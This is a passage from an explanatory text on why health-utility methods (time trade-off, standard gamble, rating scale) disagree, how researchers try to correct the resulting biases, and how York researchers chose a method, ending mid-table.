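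In the time trade-off, older people gave severe states lower values than younger people did. They were less likely to see the questions about states worse than dead as plausible, which may account for part of the difference, and they seemed less willing to spend the next ten years in poor health. The study's 43 interviews are enough to identify reasons like these but too few to estimate how common they are.

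### The effect on cost per QALY

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The Corrective Approach*, give an example of what the gap can do to an economic evaluation. Patients have moderate problems with walking, slight problems with usual activities and slight pain. This state had a utility of 0.605 with the time trade-off and 0.706 with the standard gamble. A treatment costs €20,000 a year and restores full health for 30 years, so the total cost is €600,000. Without discounting future costs or benefits, the ICERs are:

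Time trade-off: €600,000 ÷ (30 × 0.395) = €50,632 per QALY

Standard gamble: €600,000 ÷ (30 × 0.294) = €68,027 per QALY

A funder willing to pay €60,000 per QALY would accept the treatment on the first calculation and reject it on the second. A gap of this size matters more for milder illnesses, because the benefit of a cure is 1 minus the utility of living with the illness.

The students' state gives an even wider range. If a cure for it also cost €20,000 a year, the ICER would be about €34,000 with the rating scale, €47,000 with the time trade-off and €61,000 with the standard gamble.

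In the example of Lipman and colleagues, switching from the time trade-off to the standard gamble makes curing patients look like worse value for money, but it makes prolonging their lives without improving their health look like better value. Suppose €20,000 buys an extra year in the health state from that example. The year is worth 0.605 QALYs with the time trade-off and 0.706 with the standard gamble, so the ICER falls from about €33,000 to €28,000 per QALY.

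## Why do the three methods disagree?

If Ruth has a single utility for life with the pain, her 0.8 in the standard gamble and her 0.6 in the time trade-off cannot both be right. Much of the later research on this gap builds on Bleichrodt's 2002 paper, which describes four ways people depart from the assumptions behind the two methods. For each one, Bleichrodt works out whether the recorded utility will be too high or too low. The rating scale involves no risk and no trading, so we need a different explanation for its numbers.

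### Later years may count for less

On the older explanation, the standard gamble is right and the time trade-off is too low, because many people care less about years in the distant future. Suppose that *t* healthy years are worth *t*^0.8 to Ruth. Six years are then worth 4.19 and ten years are worth 6.31, so her true utility is 4.19/6.31, or 0.66, and the interviewer has recorded 0.60. The standard gamble avoids this error because the pain and the full health it offers both last ten years. (The caption to Bleichrodt's graph of this case has the time trade-off coming out too high. That is a misprint, and the formal result and the graph itself are correct.)

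The time trade-off was better than the standard gamble at predicting how the students in Stockholm and Rotterdam ranked whole lives. The gamble makes one fewer assumption, so if the methods' assumptions were the only source of error, it would describe people's preferences at least as well as the time trade-off. Bleichrodt concluded that the gamble must have errors of its own.

More recent evidence also raises doubts about the older explanation. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, interviewed 150 Dutch adults and asked most of them to compare two lives of 20 years. One life began in full health and ended with back pain, and the other began with back pain and ended in full health. The change came at the same time in both lives, and the interviewer moved it until the two seemed equally good. Someone who gives every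 year the same weight would settle on ten years, and someone who cares more about the near future would settle on fewer. The average was 9.7 years, but 37% of people gave more weight to earlier years and 49% gave more weight to later ones.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, asked 97 Rotterdam students to imagine that they would live to 70, and then to consider living longer or dying sooner. Each extra year mattered less than the one before, roughly as in the *t*^0.8 example. But the first years lost also mattered more than the later ones. The time trade-off asks people to give up years, so the second pattern may be the relevant one. If Ruth feels losses as the typical student did, giving up four of her ten years takes away about half the value of all ten. Her true utility is then about 0.50, and the recorded 0.60 is too high.

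When the researchers adjusted for this curvature alone, the students' average time trade-off value for one state fell from 0.605 to 0.558. Bleichrodt's analysis predicts a rise, so the oldest part of the explanation is the least well supported.

### Probability weighting

Expected utility assumes that a 70% chance counts for exactly 0.70. In experiments with both money and health, people typically treat chances below about 35% as larger than they are and chances above that as smaller.

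Suppose a man is indifferent between living with an illness and taking a treatment with a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death. The interviewer records a utility of 0.70. But if the man treats the 70% as if it were 55%, his true utility is 0.55. He has in effect given death a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.30, so he demanded better odds than the illness alone would justify. Bleichrodt writes this as u = w(p), where *w* is the weight a person gives to the probability *p*.

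Most answers in a standard gamble are well above 0.35, so most of the utilities come out too high. For a state so bad that someone would accept a treatment with a 20% chance of success, the utility should come out too low. The time trade-off doesn't have this error because it doesn't involve probabilities.

The Rotterdam students showed this pattern on average, but for chances of gaining years, 58% of them had it and 42% had the reverse. The drop from 0.70 to 0.55 is also larger than their answers suggest. On the smooth curve that Lipman and colleagues fitted to the students' choices, the typical student would treat a 70% chance as about 68%. When the researchers instead corrected for probability weighting using the weights they had measured for each student, average standard gamble values fell by 0.06 to 0.11. The direction of the effect is fairly well established, but its size depends on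 how researchers measure it.

### Loss aversion

People often judge an outcome against a reference point, and they tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Bleichrodt assumes that in both methods the reference point is the ten years with the illness, because the interviewer holds that option fixed.

Suppose Ruth's true utility is two-thirds. In the standard gamble, a cure would gain her one-third and death would lose her two-thirds. Without loss aversion, she would be indifferent at a 67% chance of success, because 0.67 × 1/3 equals 0.33 × 2/3. If losses count double, she needs an 80% chance, because 0.80 × 1/3 equals 2 × 0.20 × 2/3, so the interviewer records her utility as 0.8.

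In the time trade-off, Ruth gains better health in the years she keeps and loses the years she gives up. If losses count double, she will give up only two of her ten years. At that point the health gain, 8 × 1/3, equals the doubled loss, 2 × 2 × 2/3. The interviewer again records 0.8 instead of 0.67.

If every year is worth the same and there is no probability weighting, loss aversion thus makes both numbers too high by the same amount and creates no gap between them. The student experiment fits this. Removing loss aversion alone lowered the average for the mildest state from 0.665 to 0.537 with the time trade-off and from 0.750 to 0.630 with the standard gamble, so the gap hardly changed. Removing probability weighting alone lowered the standard gamble average to 0.643, close to the original time trade-off value, so probability weighting accounts for most of the gap among these students.

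The factor of two in the example is realistic. In the Dutch interviews, Lipman and colleagues measured loss aversion with three questions about gambles on length of life, each with equal chances of two outcomes. Suppose a woman who expects ten more years is barely willing to accept a gamble between gaining five years and losing three. An equal chance of gaining five years or nothing is worth two extra years for certain to her, and an equal chance of losing three years or nothing is as bad as losing one year for certain. Her loss aversion is the ratio of two years to one, or 2, which was also the median in the sample. With a starting point of ten years, 82% of people were loss averse, compared with 73% when it was 20 years.

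How far this applies to the interviews depends on each person's reference point, which researchers cannot observe directly. Some people seem to use full health, or their own life expectancy, as their reference point. For them, the ten years of illness may already be a loss, which would change the calculation.

### Asking the question backwards

Reversing the time trade-off makes the six healthy years Ruth's reference point, so she now loses health and gains years. Loss aversion makes her demand more years with the pain, perhaps twelve instead of ten, and her utility falls to 6/12, or 0.5. The bias now lowers her utility instead of raising it, even though the two lives are the same as before.

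Bleichrodt, Pinto and Abellan-Perpiñan (2003), in *A Consistency Test of the Time Trade-Off*, tested the method for consistency with 51 economics students in Barcelona. In the first session, the students said how many healthy years were as good as 13, 19, 24, 31 or 38 years with back pain. Two weeks later, interviewers started from those numbers of healthy years and asked how many years with back pain were as good. A student who had equated 13 years of pain with eight healthy years should now answer 13.

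This is a clean test because a consistent student should return to the starting number however much they value later years. For periods of 13, 19 and 24 years, the students instead asked for longer than the original period, so the reversed question gave lower utilities. For 31 and 38 years there was no significant difference. A second experiment, with 65 students in Murcia and two other health states, gave similar results. The researchers suggest that people with many years ahead of them find it easier to exchange time for health, and that loss aversion weakens when two things are easy to exchange.

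The Murcia students also answered standard gambles. Their ordinary time trade-off values were higher than their standard gamble values when the period was 13 years, but at 24 and 38 years the standard gamble values were higher, as is usual. This may explain why the time trade-off unexpectedly gave higher values in a 1996 British study, which used a ten-year period. The British weights of the 1990s also came from ten-year trade-offs, so loss aversion may have made them too high.

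However, if loss aversion is strongest over short periods, ordinary time trade-off values should be higher for short periods than for long ones, and they were not significantly higher. Bleichrodt and colleagues take this as a sign that another bias also affected the values. They mention two other tests of reversed questions. One had mixed results, and the other found no systematic effect of loss aversion. The second test gave each person a single choice instead of a series of choices leading to the point where they valued both options equally, so loss aversion may matter less when people simply choose.

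### Scale compatibility

People also tend to give more weight to the attribute their answer is measured in, which psychologists call scale compatibility. In the time trade-off, the answer is a number of years, so Ruth gives more weight to length of life than she otherwise would. She therefore gives up fewer years, and her estimated utility is too high.

Reversing the question separates scale compatibility from loss aversion. Ruth still answers in years, so she still gives extra weight to the additional years in the longer, painful life and needs fewer of them. Scale compatibility makes the utility too high whichever way the interviewer asks, while loss aversion makes it too high one way and too low the other.

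In the standard gamble the answer is a probability, but there are three to attend to:

- If Ruth concentrates on the 100% chance of living with the pain, the pain looks safer. She demands better odds from the treatment, and her utility is too high.
- Concentrating on the chance of full health makes the treatment more attractive, so she accepts worse odds and her utility is too low.
- Concentrating on the chance of death makes the treatment less attractive, and her utility is again too high.

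The theory doesn't determine which of the three will attract the most attention. The extra weight should disappear if respondents answer in other units, whereas probability weighting affects any gamble.

Lipman and Pachur tested for scale compatibility by recording which boxes people opened to see the information in online choices. On an index where 1 means an equal share of attention, durations (1.01) and health states (0.99) received almost equal attention in the time trade-off. In the standard gamble, where the answer is a probability, people attended most to health states (1.16), then to probabilities (1.07), and least to durations (0.78).

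People who looked longer at durations in the time trade-off gave higher utilities, as scale compatibility predicts. The correlation was only 0.14, so attention accounted for about 2% of the variation in utilities. The causation may also run the other way, because people who care a great deal about living long will naturally look longer at the durations. Of Bleichrodt's four effects, scale compatibility has the weakest support from health interviews.

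### Errors that cancel

Bleichrodt's predictions for the usual form of each question are as follows:

| Effect | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Later years count for less | No effect | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Either way | Too high |

The errors in the standard gamble mostly push in the same direction, while those in the time trade-off can cancel out. Suppose Ruth's true utility is 0.66, but she values later years less, so she would answer six years if she had no other bias. If loss aversion and scale compatibility make her reluctant to give up time, she might answer 6.6 years. The interviewer divides by ten and gets the correct utility, even though the division wrongly assumes that she values every year equally.

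A method with a weaker theory can therefore describe preferences better, and removing one error can make the result worse. For example, an economist who knew only that Ruth discounts later years would convert her 6.6 years into a utility of 0.72.

Bleichrodt found some support for cancellation in the ranking experiment in Stockholm and Rotterdam. The time trade-off matched the students' rankings best when the calculation gave later years the same weight as earlier ones. If the students discounted the future, the other biases must have roughly offset it. But the result would look the same if the students did not discount at all, and many of the Dutch adults did not.

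A more direct approach is to show people their own results. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2020), in *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?*, had 119 students value five states with both the time trade-off and the standard gamble, then displayed the values on an interactive graph. The students thought the time trade-off represented their views better, especially for severe states. When they could change the values, they lowered them on average. Similarly, for each of six states, more of the Dutch adults lowered their time trade-off value than raised it, although between 38% and 69% left it unchanged.

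These revisions are consistent with both methods tending to give numbers that are too high, but they are not independent proof. The Dutch adults made them by moving a slider, which is similar to a rating scale, and rating scales often give lower numbers anyway.

### Why ratings depend on the other states

When Ruth rates her health by marking a line, she doesn't give up years of life or accept any risk, so loss aversion over years and probability weighting can't affect her rating. Part of the gap between her rating and her standard gamble may therefore come from the gamble's upward bias. Ratings have a different weakness because they depend on which other health states are on the line.

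Someone placing six health states on a line of fixed length tends to spread them over the whole line. A moderate state therefore ends up low if the other states are mild and high if they are severe. The psychologist Allen Parducci described this in his range-frequency model, in which a rating reflects both where an item falls between the best and worst items present and how many items are better or worse than it.

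The students in Stockholm and Rotterdam rated one state higher when more of the other states were worse, even though Bleichrodt and Johannesson had told them that the distances between marks should reflect how much better one state was than another. If the students had followed that instruction exactly, the other states would have made no difference. A person who ignored it and spaced six states evenly between dead and full health would have moved the state up one place, or one-seventh of the line (0.14). The actual shift was 0.09, so the students seem to have compromised between judging the state and spacing the marks evenly.

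Time trade-off values appear to depend much less on which other states people are valuing. For *Exploring differences between TTO and direct choice in the valuation of health*, Robinson, Spencer and colleagues surveyed 2,022 people in the United Kingdom using four versions of the time trade-off. In each version, half the participants valued a mild set of health states and half valued a more severe set, with one state included in both sets. In the traditional version, the shared state averaged 0.667 in the mild set and 0.669 in the severe set. The difference was also below 0.01 in two of the other versions, and it was 0.055 in the fourth. Each time trade-off question compares a state with full health, so people have less reason to think about how that state compares with the others in the set.

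Psychologists also describe end aversion, a reluctance to use the extremes of a scale, which would make ratings of mild states too low and ratings of very severe states too high. The Dutch medical students' low ratings of mild states fit this pattern. Their ratings of the worst states do not obviously fit it, because these were also below their standard gamble values, so end aversion alone cannot explain why ratings are low throughout.

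### Is there a true value to miss?

Many psychologists doubt that people have a true utility against which an answer could be judged too high. In their view, people rarely have a number in mind for a health state they have never experienced. They construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes easy to think about, so a different question leads to a different preference.

Some answers in time trade-offs look improvised. People favour round numbers, which is why Bleichrodt, Pinto and Abellan-Perpiñan chose periods such as 13 and 19 years. Some people also seem to apply a fixed proportion, trading ten years of illness for six healthy years and 20 for 12, with little thought about what the extra time would be like. The Dutch adults changed a median of three of their six values when they saw them later in the same interview.

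In a stronger test, Robinson and colleagues used each person's time trade-off answers to construct a choice between two options the person should have valued equally. For example, someone who valued two states at 0.6 and 0.8 might choose between 18 years in the first and 13.5 years in the second, since 18 × 0.6 and 13.5 × 0.8 both equal 10.8. Across many people, the choices should have split evenly, but some split as unevenly as 80 to 20.

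Psychologists already knew that people answer differently when they try to make two options equal than when they choose between them. The researchers therefore disguised their search for the point where people valued both options equally, by switching between health states or by randomly varying the number of years. This made little difference. Robinson and colleagues also tried a version that did not depend on how people value later years, and its splits were even further from equal.

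The clearest case involves people who had given two states the same time trade-off value. In the traditional version, 76 people valued a state with slight pain the same as one with slight problems in walking and usual activities. When offered equal lengths of life in each, 76% chose the state with pain. If each state had a single stable utility, this would not happen unless the time trade-off was too coarse to register small differences. That was partly true, because 37 of the 76 had refused to give up any time for either state, but the other 39 had given up time for at least one.

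The direct choices are not a perfect standard either. Robinson and colleagues point out that a lopsided split may mean only that two states are easy to compare, and not that one is much better. (The Bradley-Terry model has the same weakness.)

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Abellan-Perpiñan considered whether preference construction could explain their result, since their students always answered the ordinary question before the reversed one. They had tried to prevent it by giving the students practice questions to take home. The Murcia students had also already answered standard gambles, and their results were similar. The researchers added that unformed preferences should make early answers less precise, but not consistently higher. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that the students were merely inexperienced, but it doesn't answer the deeper objection that each way of asking may reliably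 produce its own preference.

Practice does not seem to remove the gap between methods. *A comparison of individual and collective decision making for standard gamble* reports that the difference between the standard gamble and the time trade-off stayed about the same when people repeated the tasks or decided in groups. We would expect this result from a stable bias, but also from two tasks that each lead people to construct a different answer.

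The two views differ most over whether loss aversion is an error. Bleichrodt treats it as one because the utilities will guide public decisions, and he thinks expected utility is the right theory for making them, even though people do not follow it. His opponents can reply that Ruth may mind losing four years more than she would enjoy gaining them. On that view, her answers to the ordinary and reversed questions are both sincere, and data on loss aversion cannot show that a third answer is the true one.

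People have some preferences before anyone asks about them. In the survey by Robinson and colleagues, some people gave the same time trade-off value to two states even though one was plainly better. Of those who did so for the milder states in the traditional version, 91% then chose the better state when both lasted equally long. They knew which state they preferred but may not have had a settled view of how many years the difference was worth.

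## Can the biases be corrected afterwards?

Economists have tried two ways to correct health utilities after the interviews. One fits a curve that converts one method's values into another's, without explaining why they differ. The other estimates each person's loss aversion and probability weighting, then calculates what the utility would be without those biases.

### Conversion curves

Torrance's curve is useful only if its one adjustable number, *a*, stays roughly the same from study to study. Running the curve in reverse converts a rating of 0.5 into a time trade-off utility of 0.67 with Torrance's value of *a*, but 0.81 with the value Krabbe and colleagues found.

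How researchers run the interview can matter more than the method. Dolan and Sutton (1997), in *Mapping visual analogue scale health state valuations*, asked members of the public to value health states using a rating scale, a standard gamble and a time trade-off. They ran the gamble and the trade-off in two versions, one with specially designed boards and cards and one with a booklet that people filled in themselves. The conversion curves differed more between the two versions than between the two methods, the opposite of what they had expected. With the booklet, values were always higher than the ratings, especially for severe states. With the boards and cards, standard gamble values were close to the ratings, while time trade-off values were higher than the ratings for mild states and lower for severe ones.

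Torrance's curve cannot reproduce that last pattern, because it makes every rating lower than the matching trade-off value when *a* is below 1 and higher when *a* is above 1. A more flexible curve could fit, but it would apply only to interviews that used the same boards and cards. Even a perfect conversion would only predict what people would have said in a standard gamble, so it would not remove the bias if the gamble itself is biased.

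### Correcting a standard gamble

To remove a bias, researchers need a theory of how people actually choose. Most use prospect theory, which combines loss aversion and probability weighting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979. Some methods of training AI systems also use ideas from it.

Suppose a person's reference point in a standard gamble is life with the illness, which has utility U. A cure gains 1 − U, and death loses U. Write λ for the number of times more heavily a loss counts than a gain. The person is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

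w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Solving for U gives the corrected utility:

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

The formula has separate weighting functions for gains (w⁺) and losses (w⁻) because people may treat a 10% chance of a loss differently from a 10% chance of a gain. With no loss aversion (λ = 1) and no probability weighting, it reduces to the usual U = p.

If someone is indifferent at a 90% chance of success, and losses count double with no probability weighting, the corrected utility is 0.9/(0.9 + 2 × 0.1), or 0.82. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 average estimates include probability weighting. With those estimates, a 90% chance of a gain counts as 71%, a 10% chance of a loss counts as 17%, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. The corrected utility falls to 0.65.

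The utility would be different again with another reference point. If the person thinks of death as the starting point, both outcomes of the gamble are gains, loss aversion has no effect and the utility is 0.71. If the starting point is full health, everything else is a loss and the utility is 0.83.

In *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) tried all three versions of the correction on the answers of 43 people who had valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis. They used published averages for loss aversion and probability weighting, since measuring these for each person is difficult. Treating all the outcomes as gains made the standard gamble utilities agree with the time trade-off utilities. But they thought it more realistic that people see a cure as a gain and death as a loss, and the version that assumed this put the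 standard gamble utilities well below the time trade-off ones.

They concluded that time trade-off values are probably too high as well. That is plausible, because they had no formula for removing loss aversion from the time trade-off and corrected it only for how people value later years.

### Correcting both methods at once

Lipman and colleagues supplied the missing formula in their 2019 experiment with Rotterdam students. Let *s* be the share of the value of the remaining years that a person gives up. The person gains 1 − U over the part they keep and loses U over the part they give up, so they are indifferent when (1 − s) × (1 − U) = λ × s × U. This gives:

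U = (1 − s) / (1 − s + λ × s)

Ruth gave up four of her ten years. If every year is worth the same and losses count double, the correction lowers her utility from 0.60 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 0.43. The same correction lowers her standard gamble utility from 0.80 to 0.67. The two utilities are now 0.24 apart instead of 0.20, so researchers also have to correct for probability weighting and for how the value of a year changes with the length of life.

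The students spent about 55 minutes at a computer, valuing health states and choosing between medicines with uncertain effects on how long they would live. From each student's choices, the researchers estimated that student's own loss aversion, probability weighting and valuation of years. These were the average utilities before and after correction:

| Health state | Time trade-off, before | Standard gamble, before | Time trade-off, after | Standard gamble, after |
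|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities (21211) | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain (31221) | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight with self-care, moderate with usual activities, severe pain (32341) | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.279 | 0.319 |

The gap was statistically significant for all three states before correction and for none afterwards. With 97 students, this result does not prove the methods agree exactly, and a difference of 0.04 remained for the worst state.

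The result also depended on how the researchers processed the choices. In the main analysis, they joined each student's data points with straight lines. When they instead fitted standard smooth curves to the same points, the corrected values for the second state were 0.449 and 0.558, slightly further apart than before correction.

### Agreement without accuracy

In *The Corrective Approach*, Lipman and colleagues worry that their correction may squeeze all values towards the middle of the scale. The two methods would then agree whether or not the values had become more accurate. In the extreme case, a correction that replaced every answer with 0.5 would make the methods agree perfectly, but the values would be useless.

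The correction formula for the standard gamble can narrow the range of answers. With Tversky and Kahneman's average parameter estimates, answers of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 become 0.19, 0.29 and 0.42, so the range shrinks from 0.40 to 0.23.

Squeezing probably doesn't explain most of the agreement between methods among the Rotterdam students, though. The distance between the best and worst of their three health states shrank by about a fifth with each method, while the gap between the methods shrank by 69% to 86%. A simple squeeze would have reduced both by about the same proportion.

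The corrected values could still all be too low. A year with slight problems in walking and usual activities would count as only half a year in full health. The Dutch national value for that state is 0.876. The students' uncorrected trade-offs were already well below it, and correction moved them further away. (Some of the original difference may come from using young, healthy students and a different interview.)

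Correction lowers the utility of every state except full health, which stays at 1, so cures look more valuable. With the corrected utilities, the €20,000-a-year treatment costs €35,842 or €36,765 per QALY, depending on the method, so a funder with a limit of €60,000 would now accept it with either method.

Correction can also change which patients come first. Suppose one treatment cures people in the mildest of the three states, and another stops people in that state from declining to the worst. With uncorrected trade-offs, the cure gains 0.335 QALYs a year and the prevention saves 0.275. After correction the figures are 0.508 and 0.213, so the cure is worth more than twice as much as the prevention. Lipman and colleagues say they do not know whether the wider gap between full health and the mildest state reflects what people want or is a side effect of the calculation.

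### Testing corrected values against choices

Agreement between methods cannot show whether the corrections work, so some researchers have compared corrected values with people's other decisions. Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009), in *The predictive validity of prospect theory versus expected utility*, recruited 65 economics students in Murcia and analysed the answers of 46, leaving out 19 who had sometimes preferred a shorter life in a given health state to a longer one, since no single utility can describe such preferences.

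The students valued two health states with the standard gamble and the time trade-off. In separate sessions they ranked more complicated prospects and chose between them. Some were risky, such as a 45% chance of 14 years in the better state and otherwise seven years in the worse one. Others involved no risk, such as nine years in the better state, then four in the worse one, then four in full health. The researchers corrected the standard gamble utilities with Tversky and Kahneman's averages, which lowered them by about 0.25, and checked which utilities best predicted the rankings and choices.

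For risky prospects, the corrected gamble gave the closest match for 48% of students, compared with 13% for the uncorrected gamble and 22% for the time trade-off. For lives without risk, it did so for only 4%, compared with 17% for the uncorrected gamble and 26% for the time trade-off. Most of the average differences in the risk-free test were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that correction helped.

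The success with risky prospects is also less useful to a health service than it looks. The researchers used prospect theory both to correct the utilities and to predict the choices with distorted probabilities. Economic evaluations multiply QALYs by undistorted probabilities, and the researchers did not test the corrected utilities with those.

Another test is to show people their own time trade-off and standard gamble values and ask which is right. *Decisions About Health* (Lipman, 2020) gives the full results for the 119 students who did this. Across five health states, they chose the time trade-off value 349 times and the gamble value 246 times. But they seem to have favoured the lower value as much as they favoured the time trade-off. They chose the time trade-off value in 247 of the 362 cases where it was lower, and the gamble value in 115 of the 183 cases where that was lower. This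 supports the idea that uncorrected values are too high, although the students never saw corrected ones.

Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023) did show people corrected values in *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*. They interviewed 66 students at German universities, measured each student's loss aversion with three questions and assumed the same mild curvature in the value of years for everyone. Median loss aversion was 3.8, nearly twice the figure in Rotterdam. Someone who gives up a tenth of their years has a corrected utility of 0.82 if losses count twice as much as gains, and 0.70 if they count 3.8 times as much.

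The students saw their corrected and uncorrected values for each state, picked the one that better represented their view, and then set their own value with a slider. The averages were:

| Health state | Uncorrected | Corrected for curvature only | Fully corrected | Set by the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.587 | 0.797 |
| 31231 | 0.733 | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.631 |
| 33342 | 0.459 | 0.427 | 0.249 | 0.380 |

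Most students preferred the uncorrected values, although the majority was statistically significant only for the mildest state. Their own values were also closer to the uncorrected ones for all three states. (One sentence in the results section has this the wrong way round, but the averages are clear.)

The students lowered their values on average, so the correction was in the right direction but much too large. Even with a slider, which may itself pull values down, their final values were well above the corrected ones. The smaller correction, for curvature alone, came closer than the full one in every case. Richelshagen and colleagues suspect that the assumed reference point is wrong. If some students did not see giving up years as a loss from their starting point, a formula that treats it as a loss will lower their utilities too much.

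### Corrected value sets

When Lipman and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, no country had adopted corrected utilities in its guidelines. *A Feasible Estimation of a “Corrected” EQ-5D Social Tariff* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues, 2024) reports that there was still no fully corrected national value set. It estimates two partly corrected sets for Spain to show that this could be done on a national scale, but does not propose either for official use.

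Their 1,676 adult participants each valued two states from the three-level EQ-5D and answered six questions about gambles on length of life. The interviews took 20 minutes on average, so measuring people's attitudes to time and risk need not take an hour. The researchers corrected for curvature and probability weighting but not for loss aversion, so their correction raised most time trade-off values. For example, the value for extreme anxiety or depression with no other problems rose from 0.626 to 0.679.

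The choice of which biases to correct can change Ruth's utility more than her own answers do. Correcting for the curvature typical of the Spanish sample raises her time trade-off utility from 0.60 to about 0.74. Correcting for the curvature and loss aversion typical of the Rotterdam students lowers it to about 0.33. The Spanish researchers in effect treated all her years as gains, while the Rotterdam researchers treated the four years she gives up as losses.

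The Spanish study also found a disagreement that its correction could not remove. People answered both the ordinary time trade-off and a version in which both options carried the same 50% chance of immediate death. Since the risk is the same on both sides, it should not affect how many years they give up. Yet among people who considered the state better than dead, average answers differed significantly between the two versions for 12 of the 18 states (or eight, with a different statistical test). For example, the state "some problems with self-care" had a utility of 0.77 in the ordinary version and 0.85 in the risky one. For states better than dead, the correction applies the same formula to both versions, so these values still differed after correction, at 0.80 and 0.87.

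More complete corrections need more measurements. In 2022, Lipman and colleagues extended their correction to the composite time trade-off and could then correct values for states worse than dead. Children's value sets add another difficulty, because adults are more reluctant to trade away a child's years than their own. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* (Hoogenboom and Lipman, 2025) therefore measured the loss aversion of 100 British adults twice, once for their own lives and once for the life of a ten-year-old.

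Lipman and colleagues suggest that if a health service removed loss aversion from its utilities, policymakers could still decide separately whether preventing a loss of health deserves more weight than achieving an equal gain. Many health services already treat time in a similar way, by choosing an official discount rate for future years of life. The researchers point out that this discounts those years twice if the utilities still include people's own preference for earlier years.

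## How did health economics choose between the methods?

Health services needed utilities long before anyone had tried to correct them, so researchers had to choose a method despite its faults. In Britain, the Measurement and Valuation of Health Group at the University of York made that choice. The group started work in 1987 and produced the weights that NICE used until 2026. At the time, many economists considered the standard gamble the best method in theory and the rating scale the worst. The group agreed about the rating scale but not about the gamble.

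### The gold standard

Economists called the standard gamble the gold standard because it follows directly from expected utility theory. If Ruth obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules, her utility is the chance of success at which she is indifferent between the gamble and the certain outcome, regardless of how she values later years. Supporters added that nearly every medical decision involves risk, so a method that uses risk suits medicine best.

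Dolan (1997), a former member of the York group, gives the replies in *Issues in the Valuation of Health Outcomes*. The gamble measures utility accurately only if people follow the theory's rules, and they often don't. Breaking the rules isn't always a mistake, because the theory covers only outcomes and many people also care how an outcome comes about. Although medical decisions involve risk, a method has to measure how strongly people prefer one state of health to another, and it can do that without resembling the decisions its results will inform.

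One can defend the gamble more carefully while accepting that people break the rules of expected utility. The argument is that funding treatments is a question of how we should decide, and expected utility is still the leading theory of that, so the utilities should come from the method it supports. Bleichrodt accepts the premises but disagrees with the conclusion, because finding out what Ruth thinks of her pain is a descriptive task. Any distortions in how she responds to gambles will affect her answer, and using a sound decision rule afterwards cannot remove them. Bleichrodt therefore wants the method with the smallest errors in practice.

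That reply is convincing, and it weakens the case for the time trade-off as well as the gamble. Torrance had recommended the time trade-off mainly because its values correlated with those of the gamble. Without a gold standard, agreement between two methods proves little, since both could be wrong. Nobody has found a replacement gold standard. When NICE later asked for advice on England's first five-level value set, Brouwer answered in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England* that no gold standard exists for the methods or the values, because nobody can observe these preferences directly.

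### The case for the rating scale

The York group ruled out the rating scale before comparing the other two methods. Someone who marks a line doesn't give up any years of life or accept any risk, so in Dolan's view the mark cannot show how much they value health compared with other things they want.

Parkin and Devlin defend the scale in *Is there a case for using Visual Analogue Scale valuations* (2004, published in a journal in 2006). They point out that the gamble and the trade-off involve no real choices either. Economists trust market choices because buyers part with money, but people in an interview don't give up any years of life. Economists also accept surveys that ask what people would pay for something, which are about as "choiceless" as a rating scale. People using the scale do weigh some aspects of health against others. New Zealanders, for example, rated moderate pain as worse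 than some problems with usual activities.

Parkin and Devlin also deny that QALYs need utilities. In 1971, Culyer, Lavers and Williams proposed a measure much like the QALY, with weights to be set as a matter of health policy by whoever was responsible, such as the minister. If a health service aims to produce health rather than satisfy preferences, there is no special reason to base the weights on expected utility.

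The best argument for the standard gamble is that it reflects patients' attitudes to risk. Suppose ratings put some problems with walking at 0.90 and a much worse state at 0.02. A treatment for the walking problems has a 90% chance of restoring full health, valued at 1, and a 10% chance of leaving the patient in the worse state. Its average value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.902, so the ratings narrowly favour it. Many patients would refuse the treatment because they wouldn't risk the worse state just to walk normally, and a standard gamble would capture that reluctance.

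Now suppose a health service offers the treatment to 1,000 people. About 900 will end up in full health and 100 in the worse state, and the service can predict this in advance. What looked like a gamble to each patient is, to the service, a question of how to distribute good and bad outcomes. One person's dislike of gambling does not obviously answer that question. (If most patients would refuse the treatment, though, the service has another reason not to fund it.)

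Parkin and Devlin accept that a state's rating depends on the other states on the line, but cite a formula that corrects for this using the state's rank and the range of the marks. The formula removed the inconsistency from Bleichrodt and Johannesson's student data. It cannot show how many years of life the difference between two marks is worth, because the rater never considered that. Brazier and McCabe (2007), in *Is there a case for using visual analogue scale valuations in CUA*, granted that there was a case for ratings but asked what they add to ordinal data. The question is fair because a QALY is a trade between health and time.

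### The York comparison

With the gold standard in doubt and the rating scale excluded, the York group had to choose between the standard gamble and the time trade-off. In *Valuing health states*, Dolan, Gudex and colleagues (1996) reasoned that neither method is a perfect proxy for utility, because both rest on assumptions that are too restrictive. They therefore suggested choosing on empirical grounds.

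Between March and May 1992, 25 interviewers completed 335 interviews at randomly selected addresses around the United Kingdom. People ranked and rated a set of health states, then valued six of them with one version of the standard gamble and one of the time trade-off. In the board version, the interviewer moved a sliding scale and alternated between high and low offers. In the booklet version, people worked through a printed list of offers, which started with the highest chance of success or the longest healthy life. Interviewers repeated the questions with 110 of the people 6 to 16 weeks later.

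The group compared the four versions on missing answers, logical order and stability over time. In twelve pairs of states, one state was worse on at least one dimension and better on none, so the pair had a logical order. The last two columns give median utilities.

| Version | Answers missing | Pairs in logical order (median) | Correlation on repeat | Some problems with walking (21111) | Worst state (33333) |
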